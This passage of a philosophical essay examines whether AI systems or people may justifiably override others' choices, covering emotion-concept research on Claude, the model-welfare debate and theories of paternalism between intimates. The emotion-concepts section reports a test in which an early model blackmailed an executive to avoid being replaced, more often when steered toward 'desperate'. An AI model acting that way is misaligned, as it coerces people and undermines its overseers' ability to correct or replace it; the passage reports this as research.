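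The same behaviour is also probably not equally good evidence in every case. Michael Hauskeller objects that if a robot acts lovingly because someone programmed it to, its actions give no reason to think that it loves anyone. Danaher replies that evolution and upbringing shape people too. But the kind of cause matters too. A system that has learned from millions of human descriptions of grief could produce the words of a grieving person whether or not it felt anything, so its words are weak evidence of grief. A baby's cry is better evidence because the baby did not copy it from a description. Danaher partly answers this problem by counting the workings of a brain as behaviour in a broad sense, which allows investigators to examine a machine's internal workings as well as its words.

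### Responsibility without feeling

Another objection to Ho is that machines could be participants even if they feel nothing. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) follows Strawson in tying membership of the moral community to responsibility, and then asks what praise and blame require of people.

Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His conduct is wrong because of the promise, which he already knew about. His friend's resentment hurts him and so gives him a new motive to keep his promises, but it does not directly make him more responsive to the original reason. People also rarely ask why someone behaved well. A neighbour who carries boxes only to impress onlookers usually gets the same thanks as one who wants to help. Gogoshin concludes that our practices require people to have, and train them in,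 only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral rules. On this view, a robot with that capacity would be responsible for what it does and would belong to the moral community, though Gogoshin does not claim that this alone would give it the rights that other members have.

If this is right, Ho's argument fails because it relies on the false claim that beings without reactive attitudes are not participants by default. Ho's machines behave reliably by definition, so they would be participants by default, and nobody would need to show that they were persons.

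But Gogoshin is too quick to infer what people demand from what they can check. Teachers can mark only what pupils write in an exam, but they want pupils to understand the subject, and they take marks away when they discover copying. Similarly, a man who learns that his neighbour helped him only to impress onlookers will probably feel less grateful. Gogoshin accepts that people value good motives but argues that praise and blame cannot track them well enough. However, people can hold a standard even if they apply it badly, and Strawson's example of the trodden hand depends on this one.

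Gogoshin also admits that robots cannot feel guilt or receive forgiveness, so blaming one would leave a "blame vacuum", but replies that this happens with people too. Someone struggling with addiction may be unable to make amends, and Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of such people and support those they have wronged. The same institutions could deal with harm done by robots. This shows that a community can include members who cannot play every part in it. But a man with an addiction can still be kind or cruel to Jane, which is what her resentment of Charlie was about.

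Gogoshin discusses a proposal by Daniel Tigard that offers a compromise. Tigard adopts the view that some kinds of responsibility depend on an agent's regard for others, while other kinds depend on its character or judgements. A machine might then be responsible for judging that it should pull Tom back from suicide, even though it could not show him goodwill. Since human-relative reasons depend on regard, Gogoshin could be largely right about responsibility while Ho is right about these reasons.

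### Samantha and Parentbot

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu argue that a relationship with an AI would lack something even if the AI talked exactly as a human partner would. Their first example is the film *Her*, in which a lonely man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. He becomes happier and more confident, and then discovers that Samantha is talking to thousands of other people at the same time.

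A person who loves someone gives them time and attention that could have gone elsewhere, whereas Samantha gives up nothing by talking to Theodore. Symons and Sanwoolu think that even a man who fakes love differs from Samantha, because he cannot spend his evenings with his victim and also with someone else, and he might come to mean what he says. Designers could try to imitate human limits by capping the number of relationships a system has, letting its memories fade, or giving it a fixed lifespan. Symons and Sanwoolu reply that such limits would not be enough, because close relationships also require judgement about how far to favour one person over others.

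An example is Parentbot, an imaginary AI that acts as a parent to thousands of children. Each child expects some favouritism, as children reasonably do from their parents. But the children compete with one another, and if Parentbot quietly arranges for them all to do equally well, it favours none of them. Human parents also have to balance favouritism against fairness. For example, they may badly want their daughter to get into a good college and still refuse to bribe anyone.

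Symons and Sanwoolu say that current AI cannot make such judgements because machine learning adjusts a system to improve a single number, so the system has to put every value on one scale. A person who has promised to feed a friend's cat can decide whether to skip one feeding to see a favourite comedian without measuring the promise and the pleasure on the same scale.

This argument confuses how a system came about with how it makes decisions. Natural selection also favours one thing, reproductive success, and it produced people who agonise over whether to lie for a friend. A system trained on a single number does not necessarily care about only one thing. Symons and Sanwoolu mention the design of aircraft wings, where engineers want more lift and less drag. Engineers can calculate which designs cannot improve on either measure without getting worse on the other, but someone still has to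 choose among those designs. People face the same problem when they choose between loyalty and fairness, and it is not clear why a trained system could not handle it as people do.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply to love, parenthood and friendship, but human-relative reasons hold between strangers. Charlie did not have to favour Jane over anyone else or give up other relationships for her. A being that could not be a parent might still show a stranger some regard.

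Symons and Sanwoolu argue more convincingly about what people feel. They grant that chatbots can ease loneliness and may be the only company some isolated people have. But they point out that someone could in principle take a pill that made them feel loved, and the pill would not love them. They conclude that people who believe they have a close personal relationship with an AI are mistaken. The pill example doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the feeling proves nothing about the AI.

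### Emotion concepts in language models

Ho had film robots in mind, and language models make the condition harder to apply. These models learn to predict human writing, and developers then train them to play a character, such as Anthropic's assistant Claude. A system that represents anger can more easily predict what an angry customer will write next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded its internal activity on each story. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern distinctive of that emotion.

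Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, complains that studies of this kind used texts that name the emotion, so the studies may have found only a detector for words like "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence against this. They changed only the dose in a message about taking the painkiller Tylenol, and the pattern for fear grew stronger as the dose became dangerous.

The patterns also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity, the model's preference score for that activity rose by 212 points on average. Strengthening "hostile" lowered the score by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important normally scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. In another test, an early version of the model had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced,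 and did so 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues describe a pattern for "loving" that becomes active before and during the model's reply when a user writes that everything is terrible. This is the nearest thing to goodwill in their results. But the emotion patterns mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, so if Claude writes a story about a jealous husband, they follow the husband's emotions. The researchers found no lasting emotional state of the assistant's own in the network's activity, though the model may keep track of one by looking back over the conversation.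 They also say their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross think the results do not show even emotion without feeling. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts as long as the danger does. They see no such changes in Claude, only a representation of the concept of fear that influences its output as any other part of the context would. They also point out that human brains show no single pattern for fear, so a uniform pattern looks more like a concept than an emotion. This second point is weak because they accept that a machine's emotions need not resemble ours physically, so those emotions could also be more uniform than ours. Their first point is better, although a rise in blackmail from 22% to 72% looks like more than a change of wording.

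Reactive attitudes require more than emotion because they respond to what other people intend. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports one ingredient of these attitudes in Claude, which has separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and of the other speaker. A more direct test could involve two users who each give a model false information that ruins an hour of its work, one by misreading a file and the other for fun. Researchers could check whether the model's internal state differs between the two, whether the difference lasts and affects how it treats each user, and whether it fades after an apology. A positive result would still leave open whether the model resented anyone or was only playing a character who would.

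### The dispute over moral status

Anthropic treats the moral status of its models as an open question. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have and which it uses in training. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. When Anthropic gave some models the ability to end abusive conversations, it said that it remained "highly uncertain" about their moral status (quoted in *Claude ended the conversation*). When it retired Claude Opus 3, it interviewed the model and set up a blog for it.

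Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is a serious mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he states that AIs are not conscious and do not feel or suffer. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, since it seems to have evolved to help organisms survive, and language models have no bodies to regulate. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning. The company trains Claude on a document in which it calls Claude's moral status uncertain, Claude then expresses that uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have an inner life. He also fears that a system trained to think it may have rights would be much harder to control.

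The charge of circularity is a good reason to ignore what Claude says about itself. It is a weaker objection to measurements of the network's activity, although Sofroniew and colleagues trace the emotion patterns largely to human writing, which would explain them whether or not Claude felt anything. Suleyman's worry about control may be a reason not to train models in this way, but it is not evidence about whether they are conscious. He also admits that the science of consciousness is unsettled, so his flat denial is too confident. Still, Anthropic does not claim to have shown that Claude has feelings. Nobody has yet shown that a language model fails to meet Ho's condition or, if Anthropic's uncertainty is justified, that one meets it.

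In Danaher's account, uncertainty about moral status usually favours inclusion, because it is worse to mistreat a being that matters than to be needlessly kind to one that does not. This is a reason to be careful with machines that might suffer, but not to let them override people, because if a machine is wrongly credited with goodwill, the person whose choices it overrides bears the harm. In the earlier example, welfare weighs 6, autonomy 7 and the human-relative reason 2. If a designer multiplies the last weight by their estimate of the probability that the machine has that reason, the machine should interfere only if the estimate is above 50%, since 6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7.

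### Attachment and regard

Evidence that people confide in a chatbot, miss it when it is gone or prefer it to their friends is evidence about those people. Their attachment may give the company that runs the chatbot a reason not to withdraw it suddenly, just as parents have a reason not to throw away a child's favourite blanket, but it gives the chatbot no reason to interfere with anyone. A chatbot's statements that it cares also give it no such reason, as long as its training explains them as well as actual caring would.

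Proof that a machine was conscious would matter much more, but it would not be enough by itself, because a machine might suffer and still have no regard for anybody. People would then have reasons to spare it pain, as they do with a mouse, but it would lack the reason Charlie had to stop for Jane. The dispute between Anthropic and Suleyman is mostly about what people might owe to AI systems, so it could end in Anthropic's favour without refuting Ho's conclusion.

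The capacity to show regard would give a machine human-relative reasons. To show regard, the machine must treat other people's troubles and intentions as mattering, and this concern must last and belong to the machine itself rather than to whichever character it is writing. It is harder to say whether regard requires conscious feeling. Goldenberg and Gross would count a state as an emotion even without conscious feeling. Ho's machines lack both emotion and consciousness, so Ho doesn't have to decide whether emotion alone would be enough. Jane might reasonably think that concern from something that felt nothing was not really concern, however well it worked, and in that case a machine would need both emotion and consciousness.

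A machine with this capacity would have human-relative reasons towards everyone, including Spooner, whether or not he wanted anything to do with it. This would give it a new reason to interfere, but it would also mean that its interference could be an insult. A being that can show regard can also withhold it, so the machine could look down on the people it protected, and they could resent it for that as well as for the loss of control.

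## Whether closeness makes interference between people easier to justify

The human-relative reason extends to strangers an idea that most people already accept about friends and relatives, which is that a relationship can permit one person to act paternalistically where another may not. Ho calls this idea "all too familiar" and does not defend it. The example of Mary and her seven-year-old son is an easy case, because almost everyone thinks that parents may overrule young children. It is much less certain that a competent adult may overrule a competent spouse or friend. If closeness gives spouses and friends no extra reason to interfere, Ho has no model for a weaker reason of the same sort between strangers.

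The intuition that closeness matters is widespread. Duncan describes the idea that relationships affect how people may influence one another as "intuitive, almost to the point of banality". Munch and Midtgaard (2026), in *How Relationships Mitigate Paternalistic Complaints (When They Do)*, try to isolate this intuition with two cases. In one, Marc watches a stranger drink heavily in a park. When the stranger drops his bottle opener, Marc quietly moves it out of sight so that he will drink less that day. In the other, Marc hides the bottle opener at home from his partner, who drinks too much. Marc acts for the drinker's own good and without consent both times, but hiding the opener from his partner seems less troubling. Enoch makes a similar comparison about himself. Whatever one thinks of his wife hiding the candy to protect him from his own weak will, it would be much more objectionable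 if a distant colleague did it.

Tsai gives the fullest defence of this intuition. Philosophers usually ask how much harm an interference would prevent and how impaired the person's judgement is, not who interferes. Tsai adds that the closer the relationship, the stronger the overall case for interfering. In one of his everyday examples, someone throws away a credit card offer addressed to her partner, who would run up debts at very high interest rates. In another, a man ignores his sister's request to stop at the liquor store. In a third, a woman does not tell her roommate that the roommate's abusive ex-boyfriend came to the door.

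A relationship could help to justify such acts by strengthening the case for interfering or by weakening the case against it. Suppose, as before, that welfare counts 6 in favour and autonomy 7 against. A wife may interfere with her husband's choice if marriage adds 2 to the case in favour or takes 2 off the case against. But if his competent refusal means that his welfare can't count as a reason to interfere, a stronger duty to promote his welfare would not help to justify her interference, though marriage might still weaken his complaint.

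Bengtson and Midtgaard reject the intuition that closeness makes paternalism less wrong. They distinguish the Universal View, that paternalism is always less wrong in intimate relationships, from the General View, that it is usually less wrong there. A single counterexample refutes the Universal View, but refuting the General View requires comparing typical cases between intimates with typical cases elsewhere, such as seat-belt laws. They attribute the Universal View to both Tsai and Joseph Raz, though Tsai mostly says only that features of close relationships *can* make a difference. Bengtson and Midtgaard leave open whether closeness instead makes no difference, which they call the Neutral View, or makes paternalism worse, which they call the Reverse View.

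### Care and knowledge

The simplest explanation of the candy case is that people have stronger duties to look after those close to them. Enoch offers this explanation, and Tsai accepts it for some cases. Bengtson and Midtgaard reply that people can also have such duties to those they are not close to. A therapist has a stronger reason than a passer-by to protect a patient who may kill himself, and a paramedic at the scene of an accident has a stronger reason than a passer-by to protect the victim, though neither is a friend of the person they protect.

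This shows that people who are not intimates can also have strong duties of care. Those duties may still make a difference, because someone could reply that interference by the therapist is also easier to justify than interference by the passer-by. The justification would then depend on responsibility for another person, which can come with a marriage or a job, rather than on closeness itself. Enoch's wife would still have a better case for interfering than his colleague.

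A better reply is that a duty to promote someone's good does not settle which means one may use, and closeness may also strengthen the reasons against interfering. Enoch himself notes that his wife may have a special obligation not to think ill of him, which she comes close to doing if she assumes that he cannot leave the candy alone. Bengtson and Midtgaard add that people might react more strongly if their partner signed them up for a gym for their own good than if their doctor did. The gym example is imperfect because a partner who does this may also seem to be complaining about one's looks, which hurts whether or not it is paternalistic. But they are right that an argument from care must also count the respect that intimates owe each other.

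Friends also know more about each other than strangers do, so their interference is more likely to help. Tsai anticipates the objection that knowledge is then what matters, and that a stranger who knew everything a friend knows might interfere just as permissibly. He answers that other features of closeness matter in their own right. Bengtson and Midtgaard press the objection, arguing that a therapist may understand a patient better than his family does, and that a stranger with a highly effective algorithm might understand him better still.

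They also suggest that closeness could make people worse judges, perhaps because partners share each other's biases and outsiders see more clearly. In an experiment they cite, people showed less loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, when they chose for someone else than when they chose for themselves. This is weak support for the suggestion, because the experiment did not compare choosing for a partner with choosing for a stranger.

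Their other point about knowledge is more persuasive. Friends owe each other the benefit of the doubt, so a friend may need more evidence before concluding that someone cannot manage. A colleague who finds three empty candy wrappers on Enoch's desk might fairly conclude that he has no self-control. His wife knows much more about his habits, but she should be slower to draw that conclusion. If so, she loses some of the advantage of knowing him better.

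### Shared projects

Tsai argues that when a couple share a project, such as bringing up children or renovating a house, it belongs partly to each of them, so each has reasons to interfere that nobody outside the project has. For instance, one parent may interfere with the other's self-destructive behaviour because it is making her a worse parent. Tsai admits that this is not a pure case of paternalism if the first parent mainly wants to avoid having to "pick up the slack".

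Bengtson and Midtgaard think this admission defeats the argument, because interference for the sake of a joint project, or for one's own sake, is not for the other person's good and so is not paternalism. They then revise the example to support Tsai. A mother drinks too much but cares deeply about bringing up her children well. Her friends ask her husband to tell her they are going out drinking that night. He does not pass on the message, partly because she herself would be worse off if she failed as a parent. His act is now paternalistic, and the couple share the project of bringing up the children.

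Bengtson and Midtgaard test whether the sharing matters with a less emotional case. A couple clear plastic from places where turtles live, and one of them drinks so much that it threatens her part in the work. Her partner withholds a similar invitation from her. In another version, a mere acquaintance who has nothing to do with the turtles withholds it. Bengtson and Midtgaard assume that the partner and the acquaintance know equally well what is good for her, and they judge the two acts equally wrong.

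Some people will disagree about the turtles, because an acquaintance who manages a woman's social life seems more presumptuous than a partner who does. But they would probably react the same way if the couple had no project. The parents' case seems different mainly because the children need a sober mother and the father needs her help. Those are good reasons to confront her, and perhaps to interfere, but they don't concern her own good.

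Whether two people share a project also doesn't show how close they are. Tsai mentions in a note that one could see a cancer patient's health as a project she shares with her oncologist. Friends, meanwhile, can stop sharing a project and remain friends. Baumann and Betzler (2025), in *Paternalism in Friendship*, describe two men who always play tennis and then talk in a bar. When one stops coming, the other nags him and eventually turns up at his house to collect him. The man who nags may be a good friend, but he is trying to get his tennis partner back, so we can learn little about paternalism from his persistence.

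### Trust

Tsai's most distinctive argument is that closeness can remove the insult from paternalism. People let those they trust see their fears and weaknesses. Suppose a woman has often told a friend that she cannot resist cigarettes if they are in the house. If he hides the packet, his doubts about her willpower come from what she chose to tell him, so she has less reason to find them insulting. A stranger who hid it would be assuming a weakness she had never revealed to him.

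Tsai also thinks that a shared history can change what an interference means. Over the years, friends come to understand that they may phone each other late at night, borrow each other's things and give unasked-for warnings. In one of his examples, a woman swaps the cardigan in her husband's suitcase for a blazer just before he leaves for a job interview. If they have always fussed over each other's clothes, he may laugh when he opens the case.

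Even if this argument works, it removes only the insult and leaves the loss of control. If the reasons for interfering have a weight of 6 and the reasons against have a weight of 7, a stranger may not interfere. If the insult again makes up 3 of that 7, a friend whose doubts are not insulting may interfere, because the reasons against his doing so have a weight of only 4. But on Enoch's autonomy account the insult adds no weight, so the friend and the stranger face the same objection.

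Raz connects trust with control more directly. As Bengtson and Midtgaard quote him, a person may object when a stranger coerces her for her own good, even if the reasons are sound, because trust "involves relaxation of the normal standards of vigilance and independence". Raz concludes that purely paternalistic coercion is normally justified only when it comes from friends or from others whose good intentions are beyond doubt, such as the person's doctor. Bengtson and Midtgaard point out that including the doctor changes the explanation, because if clear good intentions are enough, intimacy is only one way to establish them.

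Their main counterexample concerns a woman who keeps falling for men who break her heart. She knows this and talks about it freely with a close friend. The friend sees a message to her from another such man and intercepts it. Bengtson and Midtgaard think the woman could rightly be furious, because although she is grateful for her friend's support, decisions about her love life are still hers. Her trust may even make the act worse, because she confided her weakness expecting her friend not to manage her.

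This example shows that confiding in someone does not by itself mean accepting their interference. It less clearly refutes the Universal View, which compares intimates with other people. Suppose a colleague who had overheard the woman talking about her love life intercepted the same message. He would not have betrayed a friendship, but most people would probably find his behaviour more outrageous than the friend's, and perhaps frightening. So trust may give the woman an additional complaint against her friend while removing some of the complaint she would have against the colleague. Bengtson and Midtgaard show that the friend acts wrongly, but they would also need to show that she acts at least as wrongly as the colleague does.

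They vary the case by having the woman say, "I wish you would stop me before I got too deep into such relationships." Intercepting the message would then be much easier to defend, but they attribute this to her consent, not to the trust between the friends. That seems right, because the same words would make a difference even if she said them to a counsellor she had just met.

Closeness does not always soften what an act expresses. Bengtson and Midtgaard imagine a husband who tries to get his wife to work shorter hours because he fears she will burn out. In a society with a long history of sexism, his act may suggest that women should not spend too much time away from home, whatever he intends. The same act by a female stranger would suggest this less strongly, if at all. They make a similar point about a white man who tries to keep his black partner away from a drug that people associate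 with black users. These examples count against the Universal View. The General View allows exceptions, and a defender could count such marriages among them. How convincing that reply is depends on how many marriages the exception covers.

Another argument relies on Enoch's distinction between two values that people call autonomy. He calls having the final say sovereignty, and living by one's deepest values non-alienation. In his example, he asks his daughter to pass the salt, and she refuses because it is bad for him, even after he explains that he knows the risks and that it is his body. She denies him sovereignty, but salt has little to do with his deepest values, so she does not stop him from living by them. Perhaps non-alienation matters more between intimates, and sovereignty matters less. If so, a wife who hides candy from a husband who values his health might even promote his autonomy,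 in the sense of non-alienation.

Bengtson and Midtgaard construct this argument themselves and reject it. They see no reason why the final say should matter less between intimates, and the woman whose message was intercepted evidently thinks it matters a great deal. Still, the distinction may help explain why hiding candy seems much milder than intercepting a love letter. Enoch presumably wants to eat less candy, and his wife interferes only with how he does so. But the friend decides which man the woman may hear from, and few matters are closer to a person's deepest commitments.

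### Explaining the intuition away

If closeness does not make paternalism less wrong, we need to explain why so many people think it does. One of the three explanations Bengtson and Midtgaard offer is that people may unconsciously assume a husband has consented to his wife's interference, although marrying someone does not obviously amount to agreeing to it. Another is that people may confuse interference for the sake of a joint project with interference for the other person's good.

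The remaining explanation is coordination. In an imagined village, people with a certain trait tend to drink too much if they have a partner. Someone has to keep an eye on them, which works better if everyone knows whose job it is, and the obvious choice is the partner. Partners would then seem to have a special moral permission to interfere, but it would come from a sensible division of labour.

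Bengtson and Midtgaard concede more than they intend when they appeal to coordination. A lifeguard's authority to order swimmers out of the water also comes from a division of labour, and it is real authority. If there are good reasons to give partners the job of watching over each other, a partner has a better case for interfering than a neighbour who has not been given that job. Intimacy would not matter in itself, since the job could have gone to neighbours instead, but people would not be mistaken to rely on the arrangement.

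Midtgaard has since changed his mind about part of this. He and Munch take the difference between Marc's two cases as a fact that a theory should explain, and they think closeness itself can weaken a complaint about paternalism, because of what couples are jointly committed to. They still deny that paternalism is always less objectionable between intimates. But their two cases may not be as well matched as they suppose. In the park, Marc moves a stranger's property, whereas the bottle opener at home may be as much his as his partner's. He also has to live with her drinking. These facts could explain some of the difference people feel between the cases.

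### When friendship makes an act better or worse

Baumann and Betzler take a position between these two. They suspect that the usual examples rely on unstated reasons that would apply to anyone, and illustrate this with a case from Ellen Fox. Cathy comes home to find that her partner, Steve, has ended their relationship in a message on her answering machine. She is distraught and starts packing for the two-day drive to his city, although missing her presentation the next morning will end her career. Her friend Elizabeth tries to talk to her and then hides her purse with the car keys in it.

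Elizabeth seems justified in hiding Cathy's purse, but Cathy is in no state to decide and is about to ruin her career. If Cathy had thought calmly about the consequences of the journey and decided to go, hiding her purse would be much harder to defend, even though the two women would be just as close. Impaired agency and severe harm therefore seem to provide most of the justification in the original case. These reasons do not depend on friendship, which mainly put Elizabeth in a position to recognise them.

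Baumann and Betzler build their Modifying View on this observation. They argue that in clear cases such relationship-independent reasons settle whether paternalism is permissible, while friendship makes the act morally better or worse. The name is slightly confusing, because van Oosterum's modifiers change the weight of reasons and so can change whether an act is permissible, whereas friendship in Baumann and Betzler's clear cases cannot make an impermissible act permissible.

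They illustrate the view with two friends, William and Sarah. William's supervisor has treated him badly in a meeting, and he is about to phone the supervisor and resign. Sarah knows he generally likes his job and would struggle to find another as good. She also knows he makes rash decisions when people do not take him seriously, and later regrets them. She asks him to wait a day. When he reaches for his phone anyway, she takes it out of his hands and tells him she must do this as his friend.

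The harm to William and the state he is in make it permissible for Sarah to stop him from making the call. Their friendship makes it praiseworthy and perhaps obligatory. If she had let him make the call, he could have asked her later why she had not stopped him. A stranger at the next table who understood the situation might also have been permitted to stop him, but William could hardly have complained if the stranger had done nothing.

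In the second version, William is calm. He wants only to tell his supervisor that he will not put up with such treatment, not to resign. Sarah thinks he would be better off letting it go, and when he does not accept her arguments, she takes his phone. This is impermissible, because he has made an autonomous decision and the harm she fears may never happen. Their friendship makes it worse because, according to Baumann and Betzler, people owe their friends a more demanding kind of respect than they owe strangers. This respect includes acknowledging what a friend values, trusting his judgement and supporting him in running his own life. Sarah does none of this, and William can fairly ask how she could treat him this way as a friend.

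The Modifying View explains why both sides have convincing examples. Tsai's supporters tend to think of people who are confused, weak-willed or in danger, while his critics tend to think of people who know what they want. But it is hard to maintain that friendship never affects whether an act is permissible. Friends are sometimes required to do things that strangers are not. And if friendship adds to the reasons for or against an act, it should determine whether the act is permissible when the other reasons are evenly balanced.

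Baumann and Betzler accept this for borderline cases, where the person is only slightly impaired or the likely harm is modest. So they disagree with Tsai partly about how often friendship decides whether interference is justified, and partly because they think it can tip the balance against interfering as easily as in favour. For example, Claire plans a long holiday although she is badly behind with her work. Her friend Christine thinks this is a mistake but deliberately does not argue, because Claire already has little confidence in herself and Christine does not want to suggest that she cannot look after her own affairs.

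Repetition matters in these cases too. Simon often provokes his colleagues in meetings, and his friend Stephen, worried about Simon's career, steps in to smooth things over. Simon can decide for himself what to say, and no disaster is imminent. Each intervention is mild, and reasonable people could disagree about whether any one of them was welcome. After several interventions, Simon objects that Stephen is not respecting his way of handling things. Baumann and Betzler think Simon is right, because Stephen's constant supervision treats him as someone who needs looking after and turns the friendship into something like guardianship or therapy.

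They contrast this with a single act of consideration. Sam would like help cleaning his old flat but does not ask Ron, who already has too many commitments and can never refuse a request. Ron is a little hurt when he finds out, but Sam can explain that he was thinking of Ron's workload that week. If Sam never asked Ron for help again, he would be treating him as permanently unable to speak up for himself.

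So a series of interferences can be wrong even if each one alone would have been acceptable. Tsai's discussion of equality partly explains why. A person becomes slightly dependent on someone who does for her what she could not do for herself, but this matters less if the dependence is mutual over the course of the relationship. If two friends regularly hide each other's cigarettes, neither is the other's guardian. Stephen, however, is always the one who intervenes, which may be what Simon minds most.

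Friends can also recover from an interference that was wrong. Specker Sullivan and Niker (2025), in *Friendships Need to Go Wrong in Order to Go Right*, discuss two friends from a television series, Issa and Molly. Molly sends a man, Nathan, away, and Issa is angry because she thinks Molly had no right to do so and was projecting her own negative view onto the situation. They part on bad terms but later resume their friendship. This gives Issa a chance to tell Molly where the limits are, which few people get with a passer-by, but it does not make Molly's act any more justified.

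### Acting like someone's parent

Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, gives relationships more importance than any of these philosophers do. Schroeder thinks that treating someone as though you were their parent, when you are not, is a better description of wrongful paternalism than the common one, treating an adult like a child. The question is then who you are to the other person, not whether she has the status of a child.

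Tamar Schapiro, by contrast, explains paternalism by the status of children. On her view, young children do not yet have a settled will, so an adult has nothing to override. Schroeder objects that this does not explain why a child's mother may do so much more than a stranger, or why grandparents and swimming coaches fall somewhere in between. Schapiro's view may also permit too much. She describes adolescents as people "in search of themselves", but so are many people in their twenties and some in their forties, and nobody thinks that this entitles others to run their lives.

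According to Schroeder, parents may act paternalistically because they are in a committed, forward-looking relationship of influence with their children. They inevitably affect who their children become, expect to keep doing so for many years, and have committed themselves to it. He thinks paternalism is objectionable when it interferes with autonomy, and that acting autonomously means acting from one's own self. So a parent who helps shape that self can help make it true that a choice was the child's own.

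His example is his seven-year-old daughter, who asked him to help her write a book. She would probably have forgotten the idea within weeks, but he kept her at it by pressuring her and letting her stay up late to write. Later she pressed him to find the time. He thinks his pressure supported her autonomy because a passing fancy had become an ambition of her own.

Schroeder admits that such interference is a kind of bet. Earl Woods introduced his son Tiger to golf before Tiger was two and used coercive methods to keep him practising. If Tiger now takes pride in those years as his own achievement, his father may have won the bet. Many other fathers may have tried the same thing and lost. Even a parent who wins may have wronged the child by taking the risk, or by teaching the child distorted values.

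The account also allows some paternalism between adults, but only between people such as spouses, siblings and very close friends, and only where they can expect to influence each other. This would explain why people so often overstep the limits. A newly married man who tries to improve his wife may honestly overestimate his influence over her, or deceive himself about it.

The claim that influence makes paternalism respectful is much harder to accept between adults. Suppose a husband gradually persuades his wife, over twenty years, to give up her friends and her work, until she is content and thinks she chose this life. He was committed to the marriage, expected it to last, and influenced her. Schroeder can condemn the values the husband gave her, but most people would also say that he took away her autonomy, and that is difficult to say on Schroeder's account if the husband succeeded in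 changing who she is. Unlike a child, who needs somebody to help form her, an adult already has a self, and others can override it even if they later replace it with one that approves of what they did.

### The tie between strangers

Tsai relies on features of close relationships that strangers lack. Charlie has no history with Jane, shares no project with her and knows nothing about her weaknesses. If he decided that she couldn't be trusted to get up by herself, his opinion wouldn't rest on anything she had confided to him, so it could be as insulting as ever. Tsai says that the case for interfering grows with closeness. Ho could reply that there is a weak case for it even between strangers, but would need to base that case on something other than the features Tsai relies on.

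Enoch's and Raz's examples are even less helpful to Ho, because both use strangers or distant colleagues to show who should not interfere. Enoch's colleague is human, just as his wife is. If being a fellow participant in interpersonal relationships gives the colleague a reason to hide the candy, that reason is too weak to make hiding it acceptable, even though doing so would reduce Enoch's autonomy only slightly.

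Bengtson and Midtgaard's arguments do not rule out that common humanity matters, even if marriage, a much closer tie, does not. They compare intimates with other people, and a reason that everyone has towards everyone else would not create a difference between the two groups. The Neutral View is therefore compatible with a human-relative reason of constant strength. It conflicts with Ho's claim that the strength varies with the relationship, if a stronger reason is supposed to make a friend's interference less wrong. The Reverse View is a bigger problem for human-relative reasons. If closeness makes paternalism worse because intimates owe each other more respect, then the slight respect that strangers expect from each other may count slightly against interference.

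On the Modifying View, a thin tie would make interference slightly easier or harder to justify, so it could decide only a borderline case. Baumann and Betzler apply the view to friends, but it extends naturally to Rachel, who stops Tom from killing himself. If his illness has clouded his judgement, she may stop him for that reason, and her goodwill makes the act better. This supports Ho's weak conclusion that a person is the more fitting agent. If Tom has thought it through and nobody is permitted to stop him, being a fellow participant does not give Rachel permission, and it may add to his sense that she has not taken him seriously.

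Rachel has one advantage over Stephen, who kept stepping in at meetings. A stranger who interferes once does not establish a pattern, but the person affected may still face one. Passers-by sometimes push a wheelchair user across the road without asking. Each of them may mean well and do it only once, yet she may have to put up with it every week. If human-relative reasons gave every stranger some justification, each of these people would have it separately, but she objects to the interference as a whole.

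Munch and Midtgaard come closest to Ho when they discuss strangers. Matthew stops Lou, a stranger, from crossing a bridge that she does not know is too damaged to hold her weight. Munch and Midtgaard think that people owe this to one another as members of a shared moral community, and that with so much at stake Lou cannot credibly say it is none of his business. They also count this duty among the reasons that do not depend on a relationship. But Marc's interference in the park is invasive and nothing urgent requires it, so the shared community does not permit him to hide the bottle opener. Since Lou does not know about the damage, Matthew's act is soft paternalism, which needs little extra justification. The case does not show that he could hold her back if she knew the risk and wanted to take it.

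Schroeder's account gives strangers the least room to justify interfering. Rachel has made no commitment to Tom, does not expect to be part of his life and has had no influence on who he is. If his decision is not really his own, stopping him may not interfere with his autonomy, but that does not depend on any tie between them. If it is his own, she is acting as a parent might, but without a parent's relationship to him. She could promise herself that she will visit him afterwards and help him find reasons to live, and in time they might have the sort of relationship that Schroeder describes, if Tom let her into his life.

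## Whether choosing a relationship can license interference

Tom would have to let Rachel into his life, and most close relationships between adults start with some such choice. If choosing a relationship meant accepting the interference that comes with it, a man would have little reason to complain when his friend hid his cigarettes. Ho applies a similar idea to machines that people have befriended.

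### Becoming friends

The philosopher David Owens uses the term "involvements" for the relationships between friends, neighbours, acquaintances, hosts and guests, and even people in conversation. As Tsai explains, involvements are valuable relationships that people in some sense choose and that bring obligations. Relatives and fellow citizens do not have involvements, because they did not choose each other.

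The choice can be very slight. In a passage that Tsai quotes, Owens imagines taking the same bus home as a colleague. He is not looking for a friend, but the two talk and do each other small favours, and in time they become friends who owe each other help and concern. He could have avoided this by taking a less convenient bus.

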